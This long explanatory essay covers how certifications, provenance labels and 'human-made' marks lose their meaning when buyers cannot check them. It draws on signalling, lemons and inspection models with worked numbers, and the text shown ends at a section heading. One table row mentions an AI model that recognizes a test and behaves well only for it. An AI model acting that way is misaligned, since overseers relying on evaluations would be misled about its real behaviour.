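# What happens to certifications, provenance labels and "human-made" marks when the audience cannot check them

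## What a trust signal is, and three ways its source can become undetectable

A trust signal is a mark or observable act from which people infer something they cannot see themselves. An organic seal on a bag of carrots is one, because the shopper cannot see how the carrots were grown. So is a privacy badge on a website, or the digital record of origin that some cameras attach to a photograph. A signal's audience is the people who see it and have to decide what to believe. Economists have studied such signals since the 1970s, mainly in markets where sellers know more than buyers. AI systems that write and draw have now brought the same problem to books, photographs and job applications.

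A novel might have a small logo on its back cover, with the words "Human Authored" in a circle around a human silhouette. The logo belongs to the Authors Guild, a US writers' organization. Its *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* allow an author or publisher to print the logo only after registering the book and agreeing that people wrote all of the text, apart from a minimal amount such as spelling corrections. If a language model could have produced the same chapters and no reader could tell, the prose can't help readers decide whether the logo is truthful, so they can judge it only by how it came to be on the book.

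A book carries the Human Authored logo on its author's word. The Authors Guild writes in its *Human Authored FAQ* that it knows of no "truly reliable way" to test a text for AI-generated material, so it asks for a signed promise and threatens legal action against anyone who breaks it. According to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*, more than 3,000 authors had certified more than 5,000 titles as of March 2026. In *Human Authored*, the British author Caitlin Davies, whose history book *Private Inquiries* has the logo on its copyright page, calls it "a strange thing to have to add".

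### Qualities a buyer can see, learn by use, or never check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer can check them. Phillip Nelson introduced the first two kinds in 1970 and illustrated both in *Advertising as Information* (1974). A buyer can judge a search quality, like the style of a dress, before paying, but can judge an experience quality, like the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which stay expensive to judge even after the purchase. Whether a carrot was grown organically is a credence quality, because the buyer can't tell by eating it.

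The term "credence good" has two easily confused uses. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, apply it to expert services such as car repair, where the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Other economists apply it to goods that differ in how they are produced, such as organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity. Buyers of these goods know what they want but never observe whether they got it. Human authorship now belongs in this second group, though for most of the history of the novel nobody needed to check that a person had written one.

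The sorting matters because it determines whether buyers can punish a lie. A shopper sees through a false claim about a dress on the spot. With canned tuna the shopper's only weapon is not to come back, and Nelson put that weapon into a line of algebra. Let m be the seller's margin on each unit, I the number of first-time purchases, r the chance that a first-time buyer returns, and A the cost of advertising. Then

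profit = mI + mIr − A

If a false claim brings in no extra first-time sales, it can only lower r, so the seller does better to be honest. Nelson thought the claim that Pepto-Bismol treats upset stomachs was trustworthy on roughly these grounds. The claim attracts customers with upset stomachs and turns away those with athlete's foot, and a firm that wants the first group can make a real stomach remedy for the same money. But the makers would have a reason to call Pepto-Bismol the "most soothing" remedy even if it were the least soothing one on the shelf. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because it costs the same to make whether it is true or false.

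With a credence attribute, r no longer discourages false labeling. Someone who paid extra for falsely labeled carrots is as likely to return as someone who got genuine ones, because neither finds out which they bought. Holland's *Lending credence* (2016) explains the result for organic food. Conventional farming costs less and organic produce sells for more, so a profit-driven farmer will claim organic status however the crop was grown. An unsupported "organic" label is therefore cheap talk too, and buyers who realize this should refuse to pay the premium, which is the starting point of George Akerlof's 1970 model of how such markets collapse.

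### What can make a signal believable

Some signals hold up anyway, partly because they are hard to fake. In *When trusted signals collapse*, the psychologist Tom Stafford borrows a condition from evolutionary biology that a signal stays reliable only if faking it is harder than sending it honestly. His example is the written proposal on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short jobs. Before AI writing tools, a proposal that dealt with the client's particular task took time and some understanding of the work, so a worker who pasted the same CV into every bid could not match it without much more effort. Such a proposal is a costly signal, an idea that Michael Spence formalized for education in the 1970s.

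A signal is costly in this sense only if it costs more to fake than to send honestly. The Authors Guild's fee of $10 a title for non-members doesn't meet that condition, because a cheat pays the same as an honest author. Its identity checks and its limit on how many new titles one person may register in a year come closer, because they barely affect a novelist with one book but obstruct anyone with hundreds. Such producers seem to exist. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, cite one who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year. So the Guild's rules make it harder to fake the mark on hundreds of books, but faking it on one book is still about as easy as registering honestly.

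People may also believe a claim because somebody else has checked it. A certifier is a third party that checks a claim, or says it does, and licenses a mark to those who pass. In *Food fraud* (2019), Ehmke, Bonanno and colleagues describe food labels as a way to turn a credence attribute into a search attribute, because the shopper cannot see the farming but can see the seal before buying. They add that the seal is only as credible as the certification process is strict. Holland's model allows for weak certifiers, so a producer who falls short of the standard still has some chance of passing. That chance shrinks as the product gets further from the standard.

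A claim that takes no effort to make can still be credible if the speaker expects to be punished for lying. The Guild relies mostly on this threat. An author who puts the logo on machine-written text breaches the license, infringes a trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. Critics have called the arrangement an honor system. The Guild fairly replies that every author who signs a book deal makes similar promises about originality, and that publishers accept them without checking. But plagiarism is easier to detect, because somebody may recognize the original passage, and machine-written prose usually has no original. A penalty deters only if cheats expect to be caught, so deterrence depends on how often inspectors look as well as how hard they punish.

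A trust signal does not have to be a label. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) open *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part shows that the mechanic changed something, and a customer who knows engines can see whether it was broken.

### Three failures that people confuse

The link between a trust signal and its source can fail in the item, in the mark, or at the certifier. These failures seem much the same to the audience, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

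**The item gives no clue to its source.** Readers of AI text are mostly in this position. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance. With poems, people did slightly worse than chance. Subject expertise helps less than one might hope. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones.

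Three things complicate this. People who use AI for writing every day are much better at spotting AI text, at least in non-fiction, and they can point to the cues that gave it away. Books can also contain evidence of AI use outside their prose. Dibia lists authors who appear not to exist, AI-made illustrations, and chatbot exchanges accidentally left in the text. Finally, none of the detection tests used a whole novel, and a reader who spends ten hours with a book may notice more than one who sees a page.

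**The mark is separated from the item.** This can happen even when the certifier has done everything right. Anyone can copy a seal onto a product that never earned it, or strip a genuine mark from a product that did. A stripped item looks as if nobody ever marked it, which is just as misleading as a copied seal if the audience has learned to distrust unmarked items. The Guild guards against copying with a registration number for each title and a public database. But authors need not print the number each time they use the logo, and the protection works only for readers who look the book up.

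**Nobody outside can see the check.** A careful certifier and a lazy one can license identical seals, and a shopper who sees the seal cannot tell whether an inspection took place. For example, in *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature*, the Authors Guild promised a public database where "anyone can verify a book's human origins." According to the Guild's FAQ, people can use the database to verify that an identified author registered the title and signed the agreement. That is useful, but it doesn't verify who wrote the sentences, and a reader who knows only the logo cannot tell which of the two it stands for.

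A database that identifies every copied logo doesn't show whether an author's promise is true if nobody has checked it. An incorruptible inspector is little use to people who see a product only after someone has cut off its seal. Most real signals fail in more than one way, but one failure usually causes most of the harm.

| Signal | What the audience wants to know | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written job applications | Whether the applicant has the skill and made the effort | The item gives no clue: AI tools produce tailored text for anyone |
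| Organic food labels | How the farmer grew the food | Nobody outside can see the check |
| Seals and badges on the web | Whether a site or an account is what it appears to be | Nobody outside can see the check, and many seals are easy to copy as well |
| Content Credentials, the signed records of origin and edits that an industry coalition called C2PA designed for media files | Where a picture came from and who changed it | The mark comes loose from the item |
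| "Human-made" marks | Whether a person wrote or made the work | Nobody outside can see the check, or whether there was one |
| An AI model's good behavior in tests | Whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | The item gives no clue: a model that recognizes a test may behave well only for the test |

Shoppers have never been able to taste whether food is organic, which is why the label exists. They depend on an inspector to check.

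### Undetectable to whom

All three failures concern what a particular audience can detect, whether that is a buyer in a shop, a reader with a preview, or an employer with forty proposals to read. Someone with better instruments or more records may be able to detect what the audience cannot. For example, Ehmke and colleagues credit advances in chemistry, spectrometry and molecular biology with better detection of food fraud, but a shopper cannot use these methods at the shelf. Similarly, Freelancer.com has data on how long each worker took to submit a proposal, which is a sign of effort that the finished text no longer gives.

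The same split exists in books. Chakrabarty and colleagues gathered the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI text, and ran detection software on them. The software classified a fifth of the novels as more than 25 percent AI-written. Amazon customers see a short preview but no such score. The researchers also note that the publisher Hachette canceled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, in 2026 after an independent analysis classified it as largely AI-generated.

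This seems to conflict with the Guild's statement that it knows of no reliable test, but both can be right. Dibia warns that detectors vary sharply in accuracy depending on how someone produced the text. A detector can be accurate enough to estimate a share across thousands of books but not to accuse one author of fraud, as a certifier would need to do. An accused author may also have evidence of how the book was written that neither readers nor detectors can see. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, from November 2026, reports that a novelist denied such an accusation and pointed to her drafts, handwritten notes and research.

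## How a mark loses its information: the theory

A shopper holding a book with a "human-made" mark has neither detection software nor the author's drafts. What she can learn from the mark depends on how often genuine works carry it and how often false ones do. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, combines that ratio with the odds she started from:

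posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 works, 500 made by people and 500 by AI, and nobody can tell which is which by looking. Sixty percent of the human works carry the mark, and so do 3 percent of the AI works, because a few of their makers lied. The mark is then on 300 human works and 15 AI works, so a marked work has about a 95 percent chance of being human-made. The likelihood ratio is 60/3, or 20, so the mark raises the odds that a work is human-made from even to 20 to 1.

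As cheating spreads, the mark becomes less informative. If 30 percent of AI works carry it, there are 150 marked AI works alongside the 300 marked human works, and a marked work has a 67 percent chance of being human. If 60 percent carry it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance falls to 50 percent, which is what the shopper would have guessed without the mark.

As cheating spreads, an unmarked work becomes more likely to be human. At the start, 200 human works and 485 AI works are unmarked, so an unmarked work has a 29 percent chance of being human. That chance rises to 36 percent and then to 50 percent as more AI works acquire the mark. An honest author who never applied for the mark therefore looks less suspicious to readers who know about the cheating.

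Information theory gives a single figure for how much the shopper learns by looking for the mark, averaged over marked and unmarked works. She starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. Looking for the mark removes 0.32 bits of it on average at first, then 0.07, then none. Even the first figure is low, though the mark is right 95 percent of the time, because more than two-thirds of the works have no mark and she stays fairly unsure about those. The mark has already lost about four-fifths of its information by the time 30 percent of AI works carry it, although two out of three marked works are still genuine.

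### More AI, with no more cheating

A mark can weaken even if no one becomes less honest. If the original rates of 60 and 3 percent hold but AI makes 900 of the 1,000 works, then 60 human works and 27 AI works carry the mark, and a marked work is human with probability 69 percent. The likelihood ratio is still 20 and the certifier is as strict as before, but it receives far more false applications. To get back to 95 percent, the certifier would have to cut false marks from 3 in 100 AI works to 1 in 300.

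| AI share of works | AI works with the mark | Likelihood ratio | Marked work is human | Unmarked work is human | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 20 | 95% | 29% | 0.32 bits |
| 50% | 30% | 2 | 67% | 36% | 0.07 bits |
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 3% | 20 | 69% | 4% | 0.15 bits |

Real AI shares vary widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 11.6 percent on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5 percent on the least linked. With the example's error rates, the mark on a page would be false about three times as often on the least linked sites as on the most linked. In music, the share is already near the example's starting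 point. The streaming service Deezer announced that half of its new uploads were fully AI-generated, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

The relevant prior, though, is the share of AI works among those a person comes across. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the company has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, so listeners who follow them hear far fewer AI tracks than the number uploaded would suggest. Among the self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, those with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of titles but 12 percent of sales.

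### Spence: when a signal separates

The two rates have so far been assigned numbers, but in a market they result from people's choices. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when those choices keep a signal informative. In its example, an employer cannot distinguish between two groups of applicants, one with a productivity of 1 and the other with a productivity of 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this example does not increase anyone's output. A quantity y of education costs the weaker group y and the stronger group y/2.

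Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak applicant gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so she stays out if y* is above 1. A strong applicant gets 2 − y*/2 with education, so he buys it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, and the employer's belief about education turns out to be correct. More generally, if a unit of the signal costs the faker a₁ and the genuine sender a₂, the requirement must satisfy

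1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂

If a tool cuts the weaker group's cost per unit of education from 1 to 0.6, both groups will meet a requirement of 1.5 units, because a weak applicant now nets 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 by buying the education. To separate the groups, the employer has to raise the requirement above 1.67 units. Strong applicants, who could once prove themselves for a little over 0.5, then have to spend more than 0.83. Once the weaker group's cost falls to 0.5, no requirement separates the groups.

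A lower signalling cost alone doesn't cause this. If a tool made the signal ten times cheaper for both groups, the range that separates them would run from 10 to 20, and the strong applicants could still prove themselves for about 0.5. The least that a genuine sender must spend is a₂/a₁ of the prize, which depends only on the ratio of the two groups' costs. But an employer would have to ask for ten times as much of the signal, and a bookshop can't do the same with a mark on a novel, because a mark usually comes in only one amount. Spence noticed a version of this problem. If education came only in amounts of one unit or three, one unit would be too easy to get to tell the groups apart, and three would cost the strong group more than the prize was worth.

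Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, applies the argument to cover letters. Applicants can pay for AI help, which the employer cannot see and which saves weak applicants more effort than strong ones. In one outcome, the employer can still tell the two groups apart by their letters, but strong applicants have to write better ones than before, and the total effort and spending can leave the market worse off than it was without AI. In the other outcome, called pooling, weak applicants buy AI help, strong ones write by hand, and both groups' letters are equally good. A strong applicant could stand out by writing an even better letter, but the extra effort would outweigh the benefit of being recognized. The employer can also run a supervised work trial, where AI helps less, and enough of this testing eliminates full pooling. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*,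 study this kind of breakdown in signaling in a real hiring market.

A signal can persist even when pooling has removed its information. Spence found equilibria in which everyone buys education and the employer learns nothing from it. If the employer is certain that anyone without it is weak, no applicant will give it up alone. When weak and strong applicants are equally numerous, this can hold for any requirement up to half a unit of education. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A mark with a likelihood ratio of 1 could survive the same way, with every seller paying for it because its absence would look bad.

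A working signal is not always worth having. In Spence's example, when the two groups are equal in size and there is no signal, everyone earns 1.5. With an education requirement that separates the groups, the weak earn 1 and the strong net less than 1.5 after the cost of education, so both groups are better off without it. The strong can gain from the signal only if they are a minority. By the same logic, human authors have the most to gain from a reliable mark when they are scarce, as in the example with 90 percent AI.

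### Akerlof: why genuine sellers leave

When buyers can't tell genuine goods from false ones, they offer one price for both. Suppose readers would pay $10 for a novel written by a person and $4 for one written by AI. A novelist needs $8 to make the work worthwhile, and an AI producer needs $1. If the two kinds are equally common and unmarked, a reader should offer the average, $7. That is less than novelists need, so they stop writing. Readers notice that only AI novels are left, and the price falls to $4, even though readers would still pay $10 for a human novel and a novelist would write one for $8.

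The mark can prevent this while it works. When 3 percent of AI works carry the mark, a marked novel is worth $9.71 to a reader. At 30 percent it is worth $8, and any further cheating drives the novelists out. If the cheating rate stays at 3 percent but the AI share rises to 90 percent, a marked novel is worth $8.14, so the growth of AI lowers its value nearly as much as the tenfold rise in cheating does. Even at the start, an unmarked novel fetches only $5.75, so human authors without the mark must get it or quit.

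The one-price mechanism comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where it stops trade completely. Akerlof imagines used cars with quality spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. At a price of 2, all the owners would sell, but the average car has quality 1 and is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. At 1.5, the owners of the best cars withdraw, the average quality drops to 0.75, and a buyer values the average car at about 1.13. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no car is sold. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives away as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

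Cheating tends to stop before a mark becomes worthless, because a false mark is profitable only while it raises a novel's price by more than the mark costs. At the 3 percent rate, a marked novel sells for $3.96 more than an unmarked one. If a false mark costs $2, more AI producers will buy one until the premium falls to $2, which happens when about 27 percent of AI novels have one. If it costs 50 cents, cheating rises to about 52 percent, and by then a marked novel sells for around $7.20 and the honest novelists have left the market.

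On present evidence, Akerlof's model only partly describes the book market. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels with no detected AI text made up 63 percent of titles and earned 72.5 percent of revenue, so readers do not treat the two kinds alike, even without a label. Yet in seven of eight genres, novels without detected AI text launched in 2025 earned less per book than those launched in 2023. The researchers attribute this to dilution, because the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew about 9-fold. Accurate labels can solve Akerlof's problem, but dilution would still hurt human authors to the extent that readers don't mind who wrote the book.

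Genuine sellers may also switch to AI instead of leaving the market. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this choice without a disclosure rule. Creators whose audiences value authenticity keep making their own content while AI quality is moderate, but every creator switches once it is high enough. Platforms may add to the pressure. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that they pay for attention however a work was made, and that YouTube promises that disclosing AI use won't reduce a video's reach or earnings. But unlike the car owners in Akerlof's model, some genuine sellers have reasons besides profit to keep selling. Holland cites studies in which farmers grow organically for reasons of health, soil and ideology as well as profit, and many people write novels at a loss.

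### When nobody is sure what the mark stands for

All this assumes that the audience knows the standard behind the mark. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011), in *Label Confusion*, drop that assumption but let no product below the standard display the label. The label still loses information, because buyers have to judge both the product and the label from seeing them together. A low-emission badge on a small hybrid suggests that the car is clean, but on a large SUV it suggests that the badge is easy to get. They call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join any club that would accept him as a member.

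In their simplest example, a product's quality and the label's standard are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a label, a buyer's best guess of the quality is 1/2. A label with a known standard raises that guess to 3/4 on average. If the buyer doesn't know the standard, the label raises her guess to only 2/3 and lowers her estimate of the standard from 1/2 to 1/3.

The same thing can happen to a human-made mark. Suppose readers think the mark is equally likely to be strict or lax. If it is strict, 60 percent of human works and 3 percent of AI works get it, as before. If it is lax, 60 percent of both get it. Readers see the mark on a novel from a byline that releases dozens of books a year, which they had given a 5 percent chance of being human. If they knew the mark was strict, they would raise that to 51 percent. Because they aren't sure, they raise it only to 9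 percent, so the mark does little to reassure them about a book they doubted. Their confidence that the mark is strict also falls, from 50 percent to 9 percent. On a novel by an author they already trusted at 95 percent, the mark raises their estimate to 97 percent.

The suspicious novel also weakens the mark on other people's books. Before it appeared, the mark would have raised a reader's estimate for an unknown author from 50 to 66 percent, but now it raises it only to 52. Harbaugh and colleagues call this spoiling a label, and a respected product can legitimize one in the same way. Disreputable firms therefore want the labels that reputable firms use, and reputable firms want to avoid the labels that disreputable ones have adopted. A new certifier thus has good reason to sign up famous names first.

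Adding labels makes matters worse. Harbaugh and colleagues cite a website that tracked 363 environmental labels, run by charities, industry groups, governments and for-profit firms. Two of the main labels for wood products, FSC and SFI, look similar, but an environmental group controls the first and an industry-backed group controls the second. A buyer who can't rank the labels can conclude only that a product met the easiest of them. In their simple example, her estimate of a labelled product's quality falls from 2/3 with one label to about 0.54 with ten, which is close to the 1/2 she assumed before seeing any label. They suggest getting everyone to expect one particular label, through "look for the label" campaigns or a legal requirement. That label need not be the strictest, as long as buyers know that any firm able to earn it would have done so.

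### What a missing mark means

A missing mark also has a likelihood ratio. In the first example, 40 percent of human works and 97 percent of AI works lack the mark, so the ratio is 0.41, which lowers the probability that a work is human from 50 to 29 percent. The ratio depends mostly on how many genuine senders use the mark. If only 5 percent of human authors had it, and the share of AI works with it fell in proportion, a missing mark would lower the probability only to 49 percent.

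Most voluntary marks are closer to that second case. The Authors Guild's logo was on some 5,000 titles by March 2026, while American publishers and self-publishing authors registered 4.17 million titles in 2025, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. Organic certification covers a far larger share of its field, but in studies collected by Holland, about 40 percent of organic farmers surveyed in Texas and over half of those in California had no certificate.

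The meaning of a missing label also depends on what buyers expect. In the model of Harbaugh and colleagues, if buyers expect every qualified firm to have the label, they take its absence as a sign of failure, so qualified firms pay for it. If buyers don't expect the label, they learn nothing from its absence, and firms don't pay for it. In the uniform example, both patterns are stable whenever certification costs between 1/6 and 1/3 on the scale that measures quality. Buyers in two markets with identical products and labels can therefore draw quite different conclusions from an unlabeled package without either group being mistaken.

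### Uninformative marks and misleading marks

The examples so far assume that readers know the true rates. Suppose instead that 60 percent of AI novels carry the mark but readers still believe the figure is 3 percent. They think a marked novel has a 95 percent chance of being human, when the real chance is 50 percent. At the earlier prices, they pay $9.71 for a marked novel that is worth $7 to them on average. They pay only $5.75 for an unmarked novel, which is also worth $7 on average, so human authors who never bought the mark lose money because readers don't know how often others fake it.

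A mark is uninformative when its likelihood ratio has fallen to 1 and people know it, so they ignore it and are no worse off than if it had never existed. If the ratio has fallen and they haven't noticed, the mark is misleading. People can also trust a mark too little. If a scandal persuades readers that a sound mark is worthless, they go back to offering $7, and the novelists leave the market even though the mark could have kept them in it.

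In Spence's job market, employers correct such mistakes by hiring people, seeing what they produce and revising the beliefs behind the wage until those beliefs match the facts. Buyers of a credence attribute cannot learn this way, so the correction has to come from outside the purchase, for instance from an audit, a fine or a journalist with detection software.

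## What keeps marks honest when the audience cannot check

A shopper can rely on a mark she cannot check if somebody else checks it and cheats have enough to lose. Let G be what a seller gains by putting a false mark on an item, p the chance of getting caught, and F the fine. A seller who gets away with it keeps G, and one who gets caught loses G and pays F as well. On average, a false mark earns (1 − p)G − pF, so a seller who cares only about money stays honest if

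p > G / (G + F)

If a false mark earns $20 when undetected and brings an $80 fine when caught, the chance of getting caught must be above 20 percent to deter it. If the fine is $380, a chance above 5 percent is enough. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) applies the same logic to "human-made" labels, which separate human from machine work only if a false claim costs more than the premium it earns.

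A lower chance of getting caught is enough to deter a seller who could supply the real thing. Zambujal-Oliveira, Silva and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Game Theory Analysis of Third-Party Regulation in Organic Supply Chains*, compare an honest organic farmer with one who sells conventional produce as organic. Both get the organic price, so the cheat gains only what he saves on production. If organic produce sells for $20 more but costs $12 more to grow, an $80 fine deters him once the chance of getting caught reaches 12 percent. Someone who could never write a novel doesn't have the honest option, so his threshold is still 20 percent.

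### When inspectors cannot recognize a fake

The chance that a fake gets caught is the share of items that inspectors audit multiplied by the share of fakes that the test detects (its sensitivity). Audits alone can achieve very little. *Optimal Policy Response to Food Fraud* (Meerza, Giannakas and Yiannaka, 2021) mentions a juice company that hid pipes in its factory ceiling to feed liquid beet sugar into its orange juice. Inspectors audited the company regularly but uncovered the fraud only when a disgruntled former employee gave them the details.

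Suppose inspectors audit a quarter of all marked items and a false mark is still worth $20. The fine then has to exceed these amounts:

| Share of fakes the test recognizes | Chance of getting caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | $80 |
| 20% | 5% | $380 |
| 4% | 1% | $1,980 |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | $19,980 |

As sensitivity approaches zero, the fine grows without limit. More audits help only up to a point, since auditing every item would still leave the last fine at $4,980. Inspectors also rarely choose the fine. Meerza and colleagues treat penalties as fixed because other parts of the legal system usually set them. They also note that food fraud has traditionally drawn lighter penalties than other crimes.

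Very large fines can also deter honest sellers, because tests make mistakes. Suppose the test wrongly flags 4 percent of genuine items. With a quarter of items audited, an honest seller has a 1 percent chance of losing the $20 premium and paying the fine. With a $380 fine, that risk costs her $4 on average, so the mark is still worth having. With a $1,980 fine, it costs her $20, the whole premium. If the test also flags only 4 percent of fakes, any fine large enough to deter cheats deters honest sellers too. No fine can separate the two groups unless the test flags fakes more often than genuine items. Spence's condition for education has the same form, with expected fines in place of tuition.

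If the item itself doesn't show how it was made, inspectors have to look at how the seller made it. For food, that means visiting the farm and comparing its sales with its harvest. For writing, it could mean watching people work, and McGurk and Khachaturov warn that such verification can become surveillance. They prefer targeted statements about what a person contributed, backed by the smallest record that can support them.

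### Why some fraud survives inspection

Audits also cost inspectors money, so if nobody cheated, inspectors would stop auditing, and cheating would then pay. Suppose an audit costs $2 and catching a fake is worth $50 to the inspector. If the test recognizes 80 percent of fakes, auditing pays only when at least 5 percent of marked items are false, so fraud tends to settle around that level. It settles around 20 percent if the test recognizes only 20 percent of fakes. A higher fine doesn't reduce this share, because inspectors respond by auditing less. They can push fraud lower only by committing to a fixed number of audits, even when they expect to find nothing.

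Zambujal-Oliveira and colleagues describe a case study in which this logic leads to a poor result. A supermarket checks its supplier 39.5 percent of the time, and the supplier delivers genuine organic food with a probability of 36.4 percent.

Economists disagree about whether more expensive certification would reduce fraud. In Hamilton and Zilberman's 2006 model of eco-labels, producers of conventional goods can obtain the label by deceit. Buyers can't tell which labeled goods are fake, but they correctly estimate how common the fakes are and pay accordingly. In this model, a higher certification cost can reduce or even eliminate fraud, because it makes disguising a conventional product less profitable.

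Arguedas and Blanco (2025), in *On fraud and certification of green production*, reach the opposite conclusion. The working paper behind the article, *Incentives for Voluntary Practices, Fraud, and Certification* (2014), sets out the basic model. A firm can sell a standard product, sell a green one and say so without a certificate, sell a green one with a certificate, or sell a standard one with a false green claim. The certificate is always accurate. Buyers know what green production costs, but they don't know how much this particular firm would lose in fines and goodwill if it lied.

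Fraud then appears only in a middle range. If lying costs more than green production, the firm is honest. If green production is so expensive that buyers expect most uncertified claims to be false, they won't pay extra for a claim, so the lie earns nothing. The inspection formula leaves this out because G is fixed in it, whereas here the gain from a lie depends on how many people still believe such claims. The same reasoning explains why more expensive certificates can widen the range in which the firm lies, since a firm that would have bought one may now prefer a false claim. Cheaper green production can also widen it, by making buyers more trusting.

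Hamilton and Zilberman model fraud inside the certification scheme, while Arguedas and Blanco model fraud outside it. Anyone who runs a human-made mark faces both. A higher registration fee would discourage some false registrations, but it would also encourage more people to print "written by a human" on the cover without registering.

Meerza and colleagues add that the best policy against fraud depends on who commits it. Strict monitoring works best against more efficient producers, who are better at avoiding detection. Against less efficient ones, higher certification costs can also work. But if some inspectors are corrupt, more monitoring gives cheats a stronger reason to bribe them.

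### Who pays the certifier

Shoppers can't see how food was farmed or how carefully a certifier checked it, and the sellers usually pay the certifier's fees. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits, many of them done by private firms that the factories choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29 percent of the audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, but an audit often sold for less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all.

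The researchers worked with the regulator to change how pollution audits worked for half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a common pool. A separate team rechecked a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The reform also relied on measuring the same smokestack or drain a second time, and a certifier of novels has no comparable way to recheck who wrote a chapter.

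A certifier may be able to make money without checking carefully. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and that it can still capture much of the value of the trade. In an extreme case, the certifier checks nothing and sells a mark to anyone who asks. Suppose half the novels in a shop are human-written, and readers value human novels at $10 and AI novels at $4, as before. If readers assume that every unmarked novel is AI work, an unmarked novel sells for $4 and a marked one for $7, the average of the two kinds. Every seller will then pay up to $3 for the mark. Readers pay $7, as they would if there were no marks, but up to $3 of it now goes to the certifier.

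Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, prove a general version of this result and then ask what happens if the certifier can also run tests. In their model, sellers only partly know their own quality. The certifier profits by getting sellers to reveal what they know. It offers certificates at different prices and lets buyers see which one each seller chose. Testing is less attractive to the certifier because informative tests force it to leave more of the profit to good sellers. In their worked example, the most profitable policy is not to test. They conclude that regulators should encourage certifiers to gather new information.

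Most marks are also pass/fail, though a grade would tell buyers more. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide.

A certifier's concern for its reputation doesn't reliably keep its marks honest. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, find that a monopoly certifier's profit first rises and then falls as its reputation for accuracy grows. Greater accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away weak ones. Because weak sellers also pay fees, a certifier may protect its income by becoming less accurate. Competition helps if each seller can go to only one certifier. Lizzeri also finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything.

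Certifiers with a mission may be more honest. Mahenc (2015), in *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, models a certifier that cares about both revenue and social welfare, and finds that honest labeling is possible only if the certifier gives welfare more weight. Feddersen and Gilligan (2001), in *Saints and Markets*, show that an activist who supplies information can sustain a market for a credence attribute that buyers never observe. But Mahenc points out that an environmental activist in their model may call a clean product dirty to reduce total sales and so environmental damage.

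Academic journals are certifiers too, and AI has made it much easier to write a paper that looks sound. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, find that once journals endorse some junk papers, their credibility depends on what everybody expects of them. Low credibility can then sustain itself, and trust can collapse suddenly instead of slowly eroding.

Having buyers pay for certification would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also remove a useful signal. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers buy certificates, a missing one suggests that the seller has something to hide. If buyers order the inspections, they can infer nothing from the lack of one.

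### When silence gives a seller away

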